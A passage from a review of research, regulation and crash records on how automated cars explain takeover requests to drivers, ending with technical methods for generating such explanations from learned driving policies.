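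The researchers calculated that the experiment had only a 43 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the overlays, so finding no effect on takeovers is weak evidence that the overlays don't work. The drivers were also unusually well prepared, because they had practised a silent failure beforehand and had nothing to do except supervise the car.

### Other tests of overlays

*Augmented Reality Head-Up Display* (2022) provides stronger evidence on behaviour. Feierle, Schlichtherle and Bengler had 52 drivers supervise a car in a simulated city. The car's speed control and steering each malfunctioned once, without a takeover request. Drivers with an overlay on the road scene took over sooner and crashed less often than drivers without one. Among those who avoided a crash, the overlay made no difference to the quality of the takeover. Many drivers in both groups crashed, and the researchers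 concluded that partly automated cars in cities need a fallback besides the driver.

Displaying the planned path has also worked better in other experiments than in Wang and colleagues' own. They cite one by Jung, Labriola and Baek in which projecting the path onto the windscreen improved drivers' responses to silent failures. In *Is my AV crashing?*, Swain, Kaye and Rakotonirainy (2023) showed 394 Australian drivers photographs of traffic with a safe or unsafe planned path. With the path, participants decided correctly whether to intervene 87 per cent of the time. People can evidently read such a path in a still photograph, but a driver also has to notice the problem in a moving scene, perhaps after an hour of safe paths.

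### When the explanation is wrong

A spoken or written explanation can be false, not just incomplete like an overlay with a missing box. *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) tested how people react to false explanations, using videos of a simulated car that explained its actions in speech and text. Each of the 232 participants watched nine scenes three times, with a different explanation each time. The car drove correctly and identically in all three versions of a scene.

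In one scene, the correct explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." Another version gave the right action but the wrong reason, a cyclist instead of a pedestrian. The worst version also gave the wrong action, merging right, when the car was braking.

| Participants' response | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong reason and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (out of 10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
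| Confidence in its driving (out of 10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (out of 10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Would rather rely on the car than take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

The drop in confidence surprised Kaufman and colleagues because the driving had not changed, but it may be reasonable. If the software that controls the car also writes the explanations, calling a pedestrian a cyclist is a sign that it misclassifies things, which may affect the driving next time. If a separate program writes the explanations, the error is much weaker evidence about the driving, but passengers cannot tell which design their car uses.

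Participants' confidence fell by a further 0.45 points when the announced action would have caused a crash if the car had really done it. Their general trust in automated cars was about the same after the experiment as before, but they felt they understood the cars' decisions less well.

The participants watched videos and could compare each explanation with what the car then did. A driver who hears "cyclist ahead" as she looks up from a tablet can't check the explanation before reacting, and if the hazard is actually a pedestrian, she may overlook him. Kaufman and colleagues cite work outside driving by Cabitza and colleagues, in which non-experts tended to miss errors in an AI system's explanations and believe the system anyway. Kaufman and colleagues measured only participants' opinions in response to errors, so their experiment doesn't show how a wrong explanation affects a takeover.

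### Explanations from the driving network

Kaufman and colleagues used scripted explanations in their videos, while Kenny and colleagues took theirs from the neural network that planned the car's path. They replaced the network's last layer with one that estimates the probability of concepts such as "close to cyclist", and added another that chooses a path using only those probabilities. The modified network drove about as well as the original in simulation.

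The network often identified concepts wrongly. On data it had not trained on, it recognised a concept in 77 per cent of the cases where the concept applied, averaged across concepts, but only 23 per cent of its positive identifications were correct. Kenny and colleagues chose a highly experimental car so that there would be surprising behaviour to explain, and a finished product should do better. If a car with error rates like these read its top concept aloud in every takeover request, mistakes like the phantom stopped vehicle would be common.

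Even so, the explanations made people agree less with the safety driver's mistaken first guesses about what caused the three track incidents. An online study gave 60 of its 120 participants the network's explanation of each incident and the other 60 a general statement that the car had learned from human drivers. Everyone then rated how much they agreed with the safety driver's guesses. Average agreement was 3.37 out of 7 with the network's explanation and 5.46 with the general statement, a very large difference.

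Rejecting a wrong guess is easier than predicting what the car will do, though. Anyone who has just read that the car was close to another vehicle has good reason to doubt that it stopped for a pick-up area. The study did not ask participants what the car would do next. The evidence about prediction comes from the track, where the safety driver moved the car away from the parked vehicles and it then drove on, as the explanation implied. That is a good test of the explanation, but it involved one experienced driver who had time to experiment.

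The display failed to register the cyclist, which was the closest thing to a missing box. The driver, a professional on a closed course, became more cautious only over several runs, so an ordinary driver may well not react to something missing from a display within 3.3 seconds.

### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when a driver relies on the car as much as its ability justifies. A driver who relies on it more is overreliant, and one who relies on it less does work the car could have done safely. Suppose a car detects 998 of every 1,000 pedestrians. A driver who leaves all 1,000 to the car overrelies on it twice, while one who brakes for all of them does so unnecessarily 998 times. A good display would lead a driver to intervene for the two pedestrians the car missed and leave the rest to the car.

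Average trust is a poor measure of calibration. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, drivers who were shown the planned path gave higher trust ratings just after the car had missed a hazard. This looks like overreliance, but they may have trusted the car more because its display let them catch its mistakes, which would be reasonable. To find out, researchers would have to compare how often drivers intervened when the car had detected a hazard and when it had missed one.

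*Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* is a simulator study with 30 participants, and its title states the effect it found. Calibration requires more trust in a more reliable system, but more trust in a more transparent system is only appropriate if the driver can see that the system is working well, or can correct it when it isn't. Kaufman and colleagues mention research on other AI systems in which explanations reduced overreliance in some cases and increased it in others. In their own experiment, people were more willing to rely on the car in scenes they considered difficult, after controlling for how dangerous the scenes seemed. Relying on the car makes sense if it handles difficult scenes better than they do, but it may also be most likely to fail in those scenes.

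Calibration also depends on how often the display is wrong. Suppose that, of every 1,000 pedestrians, the car misses 2, and the box flickers off around 40 others whom the car is still tracking. Only 2 of the 42 missing boxes, about 5 per cent, then indicate real danger. Drivers would soon learn to ignore missing boxes, and they would be right about 95 per cent of the time. In Wang and colleagues' simulator, the overlays were accurate except during the planned failures, so a missing box was a much better warning than it might be on a real road.

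### Continuous displays or an explanation at the request

Of the two, only a continuous display can help with silent failures. It also uses none of the time budget. By the time the chime sounds, a driver who has been watching the planned path on the display may already have seen that it ends at a row of cones. Feierle and colleagues' result suggests that this kind of information can prevent crashes, although the drivers in their study were supervising the car.

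However, an overlay on the windscreen doesn't help a driver who isn't looking at it, and a Level 3 driver may be reading a tablet. A spoken "lane closed ahead" reaches her wherever she is looking, and she doesn't have to find the closed lane on a crowded display. The lower awareness with both overlays suggests that each addition to a display makes the lane harder to find. She may also stop paying attention to a display that has been right for months, which a short simulator drive can't test.

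The two methods also fail differently when the car makes a mistake. If the car gives a false reason with its takeover request, the driver gets it when there is the least time to check it. A false box on a continuous display may have been visible for several seconds, so an attentive driver can compare it with the road. But a driver who is used to the boxes may look only where they are and miss the boy the car failed to mark.

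Neither Wang and colleagues nor Feierle and colleagues compared their overlays with a spoken reason, so the evidence for choosing between them is indirect. It favours a continuous display at Level 2, where the driver should be watching the road anyway and has to catch failures the car doesn't signal. The display should probably be sparse, perhaps with boxes only around objects near the car's path. At Level 3, a short spoken reason makes more sense, since the driver may look away until the car asks her to take over. A car could use both, for example by speaking the reason and highlighting the closed lane on the windscreen as she looks up.

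Neither method helps a Level 3 driver much when her car misses a hazard while she is reading. Matsuo and colleagues' later explanations seemed to help drivers handle a silent failure at a curve, but those drivers had no other task and could see the curve coming. A driver reading a tablet would need to know in advance that the car might fail on the next stretch of road, and look up before the car reached it.

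## Production cars, safety rules and crash records

In Europe, Japan and China, an authority has to approve a car before anyone can buy it. Its rules for takeover requests cover the signals, the timing and what the car does if the driver doesn't respond. None of the main rules appears to require a car to tell its driver why she has to take over.

### Ten seconds under Regulation 157

The main international rule for Level 3 cars is *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). It covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. Its term for a takeover request is "transition demand".

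The request to take over must combine a visual signal with a sound or a vibration, and it must include a picture of hands and a steering wheel. Within 4 seconds, the car must make the warning more insistent and add a vibration if it didn't start with one. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which is a controlled stop with the hazard lights on. It must wait at least 10 seconds after the request before beginning this stop, unless the car or the system has a severe failure. The car stops in its own lane unless it can change lanes by itself, in which case it must stop in the safest place available.

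The car must wait at least these 10 seconds before it starts to stop, and the driver may reach the hazard sooner. For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the car has to make the request early enough to stop before reaching it. At 130 km/h the car travels 361 metres in 10 seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop at 4 m/s², the normal limit for braking in this manoeuvre. The request therefore has to come at least 524 metres before the exit. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks or a load that has fallen off a lorry, the car only has to make the request when it detects the problem. The regulation requires a car at this speed to detect objects 150 metres ahead, a distance it covers in about 4 seconds.

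The regulation deals with this gap by making the car keep driving. Until the driver takes over, the car must avoid any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision and brake as hard as necessary in an emergency. In many of the simulator experiments, by contrast, the car would have crashed if the driver had done nothing. In a car that meets Regulation 157, a driver who spends two extra seconds listening to an explanation mostly risks an unnecessary stop. That weakens the objection that explanations use up the time budget, but it also means an explanation can achieve less, because the car should avoid the obstacle anyway.

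The car must also check that the driver is in her seat, belted and available. She counts as available only if the car has detected at least two different signs of it, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls, in the last 30 seconds. Otherwise, the car warns her, and it requests a takeover if the warning goes on for 15 seconds. Once it makes a request, it must shut off any film or game on its built-in screens, but it can't shut off one on her own tablet.

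One way for the driver to take over is to hold the wheel while the car confirms that she is attentive. The car counts her as attentive if she is looking mainly at the road or at a mirror, though this doesn't prove that she has understood the traffic.

The regulation doesn't require the car to explain why it is handing over control. The picture of the hands and wheel "may be accompanied by additional explanatory text", but the regulation doesn't specify what the text should cover. If a fault keeps the system from meeting the regulation's requirements, the car must display at least a visual signal for it. This is the closest the regulation comes to requiring a reason, and it helps only if the driver recognises the symbol.

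The car does have to record the reason for every takeover request, so that investigators can use it later. Its data recorder uses eight categories: a planned event, an unplanned event, an unavailable driver, an absent or unbelted driver, a system failure, or the driver's use of the brake, accelerator or indicator. These categories would make poor messages to the driver. "Unplanned event", for example, includes roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings and an approaching ambulance, and a driver would respond differently to each. But to request a takeover for roadworks, the car must have detected something more specific than an unplanned event, so it should often be able to give the driver a more useful message.

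### Supervised driving under Regulation 171

For Level 2 cars, the equivalent is UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). It sets no 10-second minimum, because the driver is supposed to be in charge the whole time. When the car detects that it has passed one of its limits, it must notify the driver immediately and withdraw its help in a way she can control. When it detects that it is approaching a limit, it must inform her "with appropriate lead time", which the regulation doesn't quantify. Such advance notice has better experimental support than explanation.

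Regulation 171 comes closer than Regulation 157 to requiring the car to give the driver a reason. The car has to inform her about limits, failures and any action she needs to take, and its messages should help her understand what the system is doing and is about to do. But the car doesn't have to show which limit it has reached, and a change in the status display can be enough. The message "Assistance ending soon" would probably comply as well as "lane closed ahead".

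Most of the regulation's exact timings concern inattention. Suppose a driver travelling at 30 metres a second starts reading a message on her phone and ignores every warning. Within 5 seconds the car must warn her to look at the road, and within 8 it must strengthen that warning. Within 13 seconds it must signal her to take direct control, and within 18 it must begin to bring itself to a safe stop. By then it may have travelled 540 metres. A manufacturer can make the car act sooner, but the rule still allows a long glance away from a road the driver is supposed to be watching.

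The 2024 text also required hands on the wheel. In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed rules that allow hands-off driving on motorways and let the car start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation (European Transport Safety Council, *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, 2026). The council, a campaign group, considers this technology risky. When the car misses a hazard, a driver whose hands are off the wheel has to take hold of it before steering.

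Manufacturers must also publish free material about the system's limits, in language that people without technical knowledge can follow. UNECE concedes that it can't guarantee anyone reads or understands this material, and a manual alone was not enough for some drivers in Matsuo and colleagues' study.

### China, Britain and the United States

China issued its first compulsory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 driving, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide. The car must drive at least as safely as a qualified and attentive person, and a Level 3 car must monitor whether its driver can take over. *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* (蔺, 2026), in the newspaper *Beijing Business Today*, adds that the standard specifies how the car signals that the automation is ready, active or switching off. Manufacturers must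 explain the system's limits and the driver's changing role, for example through their websites or the car's screens.

Both accounts describe general information about the system, which a driver might read months before needing it. Neither mentions a duty to give the reason for an individual takeover request.

Under an earlier draft of the Chinese rules, if the driver didn't respond, the car would have to carry out a strategy that could include moving out of the way of traffic before stopping (Caixin, *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars*, February 2026). Moving out of the way first would be safer than stopping in a live lane, which Regulation 157 sometimes accepts.

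The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* explains that British approval of Level 3 lane-keeping cars relies on Regulation 157. The text accompanying the takeover request is therefore optional for those cars too. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also uses the term "transition demand" and leaves much of the technical detail to later regulations.

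The United States has no federal safety standard for takeover requests, and manufacturers certify their own cars. Some states have their own rules. California's vehicle code requires an autonomous car to alert its operator when it detects a failure in the technology, and to be able to stop if the operator doesn't or can't take control. The code doesn't require the alert to identify what failed.

| | Regulation 157 (Level 3) | Regulation 171 (Level 2, 2024 text) | GB 44721-2026 (Levels 3 and 4) |
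|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Picture of hands and wheel, with sound or vibration; stronger within 4 seconds | Messages about limits, failures and required actions | Signals for ready, active and exit |
| Time | At least 10 seconds before a stop begins, except after severe failures | "Appropriate lead time" before a known limit | No figure in the published summaries |
| Driver monitoring | Seat, belt and at least two signs of availability | Hands and eyes | Ability to take over, at Level 3 |
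| If nobody responds | Controlled stop, in lane if necessary | Safe stop | Minimal risk strategy |
| Reason for the request | Optional text; visual signal for failures | Notice of a limit, without having to identify it | None mentioned in the published summaries |

In a formal notice, the United Nations (2026) announced that on 28 July 2026 it had received a draft of a broader rule, Regulation 185, which covers automated driving systems in general. The draft counts as adopted after six months unless enough countries object. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists a proposal from Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC for stricter handover rules for such systems. If there was too little time for a handover, the car would have to bring itself to a safe condition instead of starting one. This would rule out the late requests in which a spoken reason does most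 harm.

### A takeover in a Mercedes

Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot was the first system to win approval under Regulation 157, from Germany's motor transport authority in December 2021. It drives the car on suitable motorways, at first up to 60 km/h and later up to 95 km/h in Germany. Suppose a driver is watching a film on the central screen at 95 km/h when an ambulance approaches from behind with its siren on. Drive Pilot has microphones and a rear camera to detect emergency vehicles, and it hands over when one approaches. From the regulation and Mercedes's public description of the system, the sequence would go like this:

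1. The car issues a visual and an audible request, and the film stops. The car keeps driving.
2. Within 4 seconds, the warning becomes more insistent and includes a vibration or another signal the driver can feel.
3. If she takes the wheel and looks at the road, the system switches off and she is driving.
4. If she hasn't responded after 10 seconds, by which time the car has covered 264 metres, it begins to brake and switches on the hazard lights.
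5. Braking at 4 m/s², it stops after another 6.6 seconds and 87 metres.
6. The car calls the emergency services and unlocks its doors, so that rescuers can reach her if she is ill.

Mercedes describes the prompts as increasingly urgent, but its description of the sequence doesn't mention a reason for the request. In this example, the driver would probably look ahead first and see an ordinary motorway. If the prompt included the words "ambulance behind", she would check the mirror. Drive Pilot also has a sensor in the wheel well that detects a wet road, and a driver who has been watching a film could easily miss that the wet road was the cause. A reason may therefore be more useful in these cases than for the plainly visible hazards in many simulator studies.

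### Crashes in which control came back too late

Official investigations are the best record of failed handovers, but the best-documented cases involve test cars and Level 2 cars. These cases are useful mainly for checking whether the driver lacked an explanation for the handover or something more basic.

An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg on 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and the employee responsible for supervising it had been watching a video on her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash in its 2019 report.

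| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The software switches between "other" and "vehicle" |
| 2.6 | It classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.2 | It recognises a coming collision, but waits for a second, a delay Uber had built in to prevent false alarms |
| 0.2 | The car begins to slow down and sounds an alert |
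| 0.02 | The operator takes hold of the wheel |

The alert came a fifth of a second before the collision, too late for any explanation, and the operator braked only after the impact. An earlier alarm might have saved Herzberg even without an explanation. The car was travelling at about 20 metres a second. If the operator had taken 1.5 seconds to look up and press the brake, and then braked at 8 m/s², the car would have stopped in about 55 metres, so an alarm about 3 seconds before the impact would have been early enough. A spoken explanation might have made things worse, because the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian and would have announced a vehicle or a bicycle, depending on the moment.

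A Tesla Model X crashed in Mountain View, California, five days later, and the car gave no warning. According to the NTSB's 2020 report, the car was using Autopilot, a Level 2 system, when it steered out of its lane 5.9 seconds before the crash. It entered the paved area between the motorway and an exit and accelerated from 62 to about 71 mph before hitting the end of a concrete barrier. The driver, who died, had a game running on his phone, and the car detected no hands on the wheel in the last 6 seconds.

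This was a silent failure, so there was no takeover request to explain. The driver already knew that the car steered towards the barrier at this spot, and had told family and a friend about it. Knowing the car's limits seemed to help the undistracted drivers in Matsuo and colleagues' experiment, but this driver wasn't watching the road when the car steered towards the barrier again.

The third crash is the most relevant to explanations, because the car named the hazard. On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 was travelling at 116 km/h on an expressway in the Chinese province of Anhui, with a Level 2 system steering. Roadworks had closed its side of the road and diverted traffic onto the opposite carriageway. Xiaomi published this timeline three days later:

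| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:36:48 | The car warns the driver that her hands are off the wheel |
| 22:44:24 | It warns of an obstacle ahead and begins to slow down |
| 22:44:25 | The driver is in control, steering left and pressing the brake 31 per cent of the way |
| 22:44:26 | She presses the brake 38 per cent of the way |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hits a concrete barrier |

Three people died. The driver had control of the car within about a second of the warning, which is fast, and she knew there was an obstacle. With full braking at 8 m/s² after a one-second delay, a car at 116 km/h needs about 97 metres to stop, which it covers in 3 seconds at that speed. According to the timeline, she had between 2 and 4 seconds, so the hardest possible braking might or might not have been enough. The message "Brake hard" might have helped her more than a better description of the obstacle.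 A warning of the diversion 15 seconds earlier would have helped far more, if the car could have detected the roadworks or had them on its map. The timeline comes from the manufacturer, which had an interest in the outcome, and it records only whole seconds.

Hands-free Level 2 systems have had fatal crashes too. In February and March 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using Ford's BlueCruise system hit stationary vehicles at night, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. The NTSB investigated both crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration reported that Ford had designed the system not to respond to stationary objects detected when the car is travelling at 62 mph or more, to avoid braking for false alarms. A car could explain this limit in advance, for instance the first time a driver switches the system on at motorway speed, though she might not remember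 it months later.

In all these crashes, drivers would have gained most from an earlier warning or from watching the road. This doesn't show that giving drivers a reason for a handover is useless, because investigators report on crashes and not on drivers who hear "lane closed ahead" and calmly change lanes. Nobody knows how many drivers received similar warnings, with or without a reason, and avoided a crash.

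Better records could fill part of the gap. The recorder that Regulation 157 requires stores the time and cause of each takeover request and how the driver switched the system off, but it doesn't have to store the message the driver received. Its times need to be accurate only to within a second, which is too coarse to detect a small reduction in takeover time from a single event, although averages over many events would help. Because the recorder also identifies the software version, a carmaker could give half its cars a version that states the reason for each request and compare thousands of real takeovers. The research lacks a field experiment like this, which would have to measure takeover quality, such as hard braking, as well as time.

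### Watching drivers on ordinary roads

Field studies can cover the uneventful takeovers that crash investigators miss. In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), Fridman and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) recorded 21 Teslas on ordinary roads. The drivers used Autopilot for some 112,000 miles, about a third of the distance they drove, and the researchers analysed nearly 19,000 occasions when it was switched off. They concluded that these drivers generally stayed alert enough to deal with difficult situations.

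This is encouraging for Level 2, but a Level 3 driver would be less prepared, since she may look away for half an hour. The drivers had also agreed to cameras in their cars, which may have made them more careful. In this study, as in most field studies, the drivers took over because they had noticed something themselves, so they had less need for an explanation.

In *The Trouble with Autopilots*, Brown and Laurier (2017) used publicly available videos, including ones drivers had uploaded to YouTube, to study how people make sense of what Teslas on Autopilot and Google's self-driving cars do. They focused on movement, because drivers read intentions into the way a car slows down or drifts in its lane. The movements of a car with automation on can therefore mislead both its own driver and others around it. Brown and Laurier recommended making the automation's actions more transparent to both.

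The videos show drivers learning how their own car behaves in real traffic, which simulators tend to miss. But people choose what to upload, and a frightening takeover or an impressive piece of driving probably attracts more viewers than an uneventful hour, so the videos can't establish how often takeovers go wrong. Drivers who film and comment on a drive are also unusually attentive. The videos are better evidence that drivers want to know why the car acts as it does than that this knowledge makes them safer.

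### Carmakers divided over Level 3

At the end of 2026, few people can buy a Level 3 car. Mercedes, the only company to have introduced the technology in the United States, halted its programme there because the system worked only at low speeds, in restricted conditions and in certain areas, which reduced demand, Reuters reported in an article published by TimesLIVE. Mercedes plans an improved version in a few years. BMW, which had offered a Level 3 system in its 7 Series, is also pulling back. Stellantis has shelved its system because of high costs, technical problems and doubts about demand.

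Ford, by contrast, plans to offer eyes-off driving on affordable electric models from 2028. General Motors is aiming for the same year, and Honda also has plans to offer it. China cleared its first Level 3 car in December 2025, and 蔺 reports that two models had conditional approval that year. Ji Xuehong, a Chinese researcher whom 蔺 interviewed, expects Level 3 cars to reach the market in large numbers between late 2026 and 2027.

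Some people in the industry think carmakers should skip Level 3, and handovers are one of their main reasons. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith told Reuters that a Level 3 car has to detect that it needs help, warn the driver and keep driving until the driver responds. He estimated that this takes at least 6 seconds and probably much longer, or several hundred metres at motorway speed. A car that can do this is already close to Level 4. Smith thinks it makes more sense to build a Level 4 car that doesn't need a driver to take over, as long as it works in enough places to be useful.

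According to a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, developing a Level 3 motorway system costs up to $1.5 billion, about twice as much as a Level 2 system that also works in cities. John Krafcik, who used to run the driverless-taxi company Waymo, told Reuters that Level 3 isn't worth the effort. With Level 3, a company could also become liable for crashes that it can now blame on an inattentive driver.

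Defenders of Level 3 reply that drivers can benefit from it long before Level 4 is ready for private cars. Doug Field, who leads Ford's electric vehicle work, argues that it can start saving people time immediately and at an affordable price. Ford and Waymo both have a commercial stake in the question, since Ford hopes to sell the technology and Waymo's driverless taxis compete with it. Another argument for Level 3 is that skipping it would leave many drivers at Level 2, where they have to catch failures the car doesn't warn them about and no rule guarantees them 10 seconds to take over. The Mountain View, Anhui and BlueCruise crashes all involved Level 2 cars. If a Level 3 car really can keep avoiding collisions while it waits for its driver, its handovers should be safer than the ones drivers already face.

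The reply depends on how reliably cars meet that condition, and so few are on the road that there isn't enough public data to judge. The objection is strongest for sudden problems such as a severe system failure, when the car may be unable to drive on safely, and much weaker for planned handovers. A Level 4 car that works only on motorways would also have to return control at the exit if its owner wanted to drive home. It could give her several minutes' notice and explain why in as much detail as she liked, because it could park safely if she didn't respond.

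## Methods for generating explanations from learned driving policies

If a car hands over control because its map lists roadworks, the message is easy to produce, because an engineer programmed the rule that triggers the request and can attach the words "lane closed ahead" to it. A learned policy has no such rule. At the same lane closure, it might output a steering value of −0.05 and a braking value of 0.4, neither of which refers to a lane, a barrier or a lorry.

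Lu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a policy of this kind in a simulator. It takes in images from six cameras, plus data on the road, the route and the car's motion, and outputs one number for steering and one for accelerating or braking. To make the policy easier to interpret, they decoded the network's internal features into an overhead map of the surrounding vehicles. An engineer can use the map to check whether the network has detected a lorry, but not whether the lorry is why the car is braking.

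In *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out that nobody can trace the role of every parameter in a large network. Researchers can instead build a policy from parts that people can follow, such as a decision tree, or explain a network's outputs afterwards, for instance by highlighting the parts of an image that influenced them. Kenny and colleagues built explanations into the network by making it base its path on named concepts. An engineer has time to study either kind of explanation, but a driver needs one that comes early and takes a second or two to hear.

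### Simulating what could go wrong

Tabrez and colleagues proposed a method that doesn't look inside the network at all. The software simulates what could happen next, picks out the futures that end badly and describes what they have in common. It works in five steps:

1. **Simulate.** The software draws *k* control inputs at random from a model of the car and its surroundings, and runs one rollout for each. Every rollout produces a state and an expected reward. The designer sets *k*, weighing accuracy and the complexity of the traffic against the time the driver needs to regain awareness.
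2. **Cluster.** It groups the rollouts by reward, using a Gaussian mixture model.
3. **Estimate probabilities.** The share of rollouts that fall into a cluster is the cluster's estimated probability.
4. **Flag.** If a cluster is likely enough and its average reward is low enough, the software treats it as a probable failure.
5. **Describe.** It looks for the shortest combination of predicates (statements that are either true or false of a state) that describes the flagged states.

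A Gaussian mixture treats the rewards as if they came from several overlapping bell curves. The density of rewards is

*p*(*r*) = *w*₁*N*(*r*; *μ*₁, *σ*₁²) + … + *w*ₘ*N*(*r*; *μ*ₘ, *σ*ₘ²),

where each *N* is a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and the weights *w* add up to 1. The software fits the curves by expectation-maximization, which alternates between two calculations. It estimates how likely each rollout is to belong to each curve, then adjusts the curves to fit those estimates, and repeats this until the curves barely change.

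In an invented example, a car is approaching a closed lane, and its software runs 1,000 rollouts of the next 15 seconds. The reward is 1 for each second of smooth progress, −100 for hitting the barrier and −300 for hitting a person.

| Cluster | Rollouts | Probability | Average reward | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 720 | 0.72 | 14 | The car changes lanes in time |
| B | 250 | 0.25 | −90 | The car hits the barrier |
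| C | 30 | 0.03 | −290 | The car hits a worker who steps into the road |

Suppose the software flags a cluster if its probability is at least 0.05 and its average reward is below −50. Only cluster B meets both conditions. The software then has to find a description that is true of the 250 states in cluster B and false of the 720 harmless ones. It checks its predicates against the state of each rollout shortly before the barrier.

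| Predicate | True in cluster B (of 250) | True in cluster A (of 720) |
|---|---|---|
| The car's lane is closed ahead | 250 | 310 |
| The lane to the left is occupied | 250 | 160 |
| The road is wet | 250 | 720 |
| Lane closed ahead *and* left lane occupied | 250 | 0 |

Only the combination of a closed lane ahead and an occupied left lane separates the two clusters. Each condition also occurs alone in harmless rollouts. In 310 of them, the car is still in the closed lane but has a gap beside it, and in another 160 it has already moved over and there is traffic in the lane beyond. The wet road does not help distinguish the clusters, so the message leaves it out and is "Lane closed ahead, left lane occupied". These six words take 2.4 seconds at the speaking rate used earlier.

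Finding the shortest description gets harder as the list of predicates grows. Twenty predicates already have more than a million combinations of true and false. An earlier method by Hayes and Shah needed time and memory that grew exponentially, which ruled it out for most real problems. Tabrez and colleagues replaced it with integer programming, a standard technique for choosing the set of yes-or-no options that minimizes a given quantity while meeting certain conditions. They report that this is faster by several orders of magnitude.

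The resulting message is about the road, which suits a driver who has to act. But using separate thresholds for probability and reward has a weakness. In this example, the software ignored a 3 per cent chance of hitting a worker because that was below the probability threshold. Multiplying each probability by the size of the loss gives 22.5 for the barrier and 8.7 for the worker, so a single threshold of 5 on that product would have flagged both.

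Clustering by reward alone can also group different hazards together. If hitting a fallen load also carried a 100-point penalty, those rollouts would land in cluster B with the barrier, and the description would have to cover both. The software can only use predicates that someone has given it, so without one for an ambulance, it can't produce the message "ambulance behind". It also can't simulate a pedestrian the car has failed to detect, so the method doesn't help with silent failures.

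Besides their comparison of alert wordings, Tabrez and colleagues planned a second simulator study, which would have tested the algorithm's messages against a standard alarm. They don't appear to have published results from either.

### Foreseeing the handover with logic and planning

Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues (2020), a group in Saarland and Dresden, put more weight on predicting the handover early. In *Safe Handover in Mixed-Initiative Control for Cyber-Physical Systems*, they combined three kinds of software.

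A planner simulates where the car's current decisions will lead, using a simplified model of the world made up of features such as the car's position and speed and actions such as changing lanes. A second component checks the predicted states against a list of dangerous situations and reports how critical the route is, based on the number and severity of those it finds. It does this using description logic, a formal language for stating facts and rules about categories of things. A language generator then turns the logical description into a sentence, which should be short enough not to overload the driver.

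For the closing lane, an engineer might write a rule that matches if "the car's lane closes within 30 seconds and the next lane stays occupied until then". This rule already contains the reason for the handover. In the method of Tabrez and colleagues, the software first finds the danger and then works out a description. That method can catch any outcome with a low reward, including one that no engineer thought of, whereas the logical rules catch only the situations engineers have listed. But an engineer can read and check the list of rules, which is much harder with a set of simulated rewards.

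The planner also allows the car to notify the driver in advance. Without it, according to Wiehr and colleagues, the logic component could explain a handover only when the handover was already due. The planner can also look for another route or manoeuvre that avoids the handover, which would be better for the driver than any message. Its weakness is that it has to predict other people's driving. A lorry alongside now may well be somewhere else in 30 seconds, and a car that gave notice of every possible problem would soon annoy its driver.

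In a later simulator experiment, Wiehr and colleagues found that drivers preferred advance notice, but they examined only the user's side, so the experiment doesn't show whether the planner can do this reliably.

### Tracing a decision to past mistakes

Some researchers look for explanations in a learned policy's training history. In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) traced a driving agent's choices to the mistakes it made in training. The agent drives a simulated 232-metre loop with four right turns, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. Every 0.2 seconds it picks one of nine combinations of steering and pedals.

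It has no neural network. A table holds a value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each action *a* in each situation *s*, and the agent picks the action with the highest value. After each step in training, the software updates the table:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α*[*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)].

Here *r* is the reward, *s*′ is the next situation, the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available in *s*′, and *α* sets how far the value moves. Irfan and colleagues logged every update, so they could replay the training exactly while leaving some updates out.

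An update counted as a bad experience if it involved an event such as a collision, leaving the road or failing to yield to a pedestrian. One replay left out all the bad experiences from the final part of training. Another kept them but removed their penalties. The fully trained agent reached the goal from 33 of 40 starting positions, but the agents from the two replays reached it from none.

That is a large difference, but the bad experiences made up 22 per cent of the updates in that stage of training. Irfan and colleagues didn't try leaving out the same number of ordinary updates, so some of the damage may come from removing so many updates. In four of the five earlier stages, leaving out the bad experiences made almost no difference.

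Their analysis of single decisions is more convincing. They examined 47 decisions made shortly before one of the altered agents failed, and looked for the smallest group of bad experiences that explained why the fully trained agent would have acted differently. In 46 cases, removing such a group or its penalties made the trained agent switch to the failed agent's choice. The median group contained one experience. Removing the same number of other bad experiences, chosen at random, never changed the trained agent's choice.

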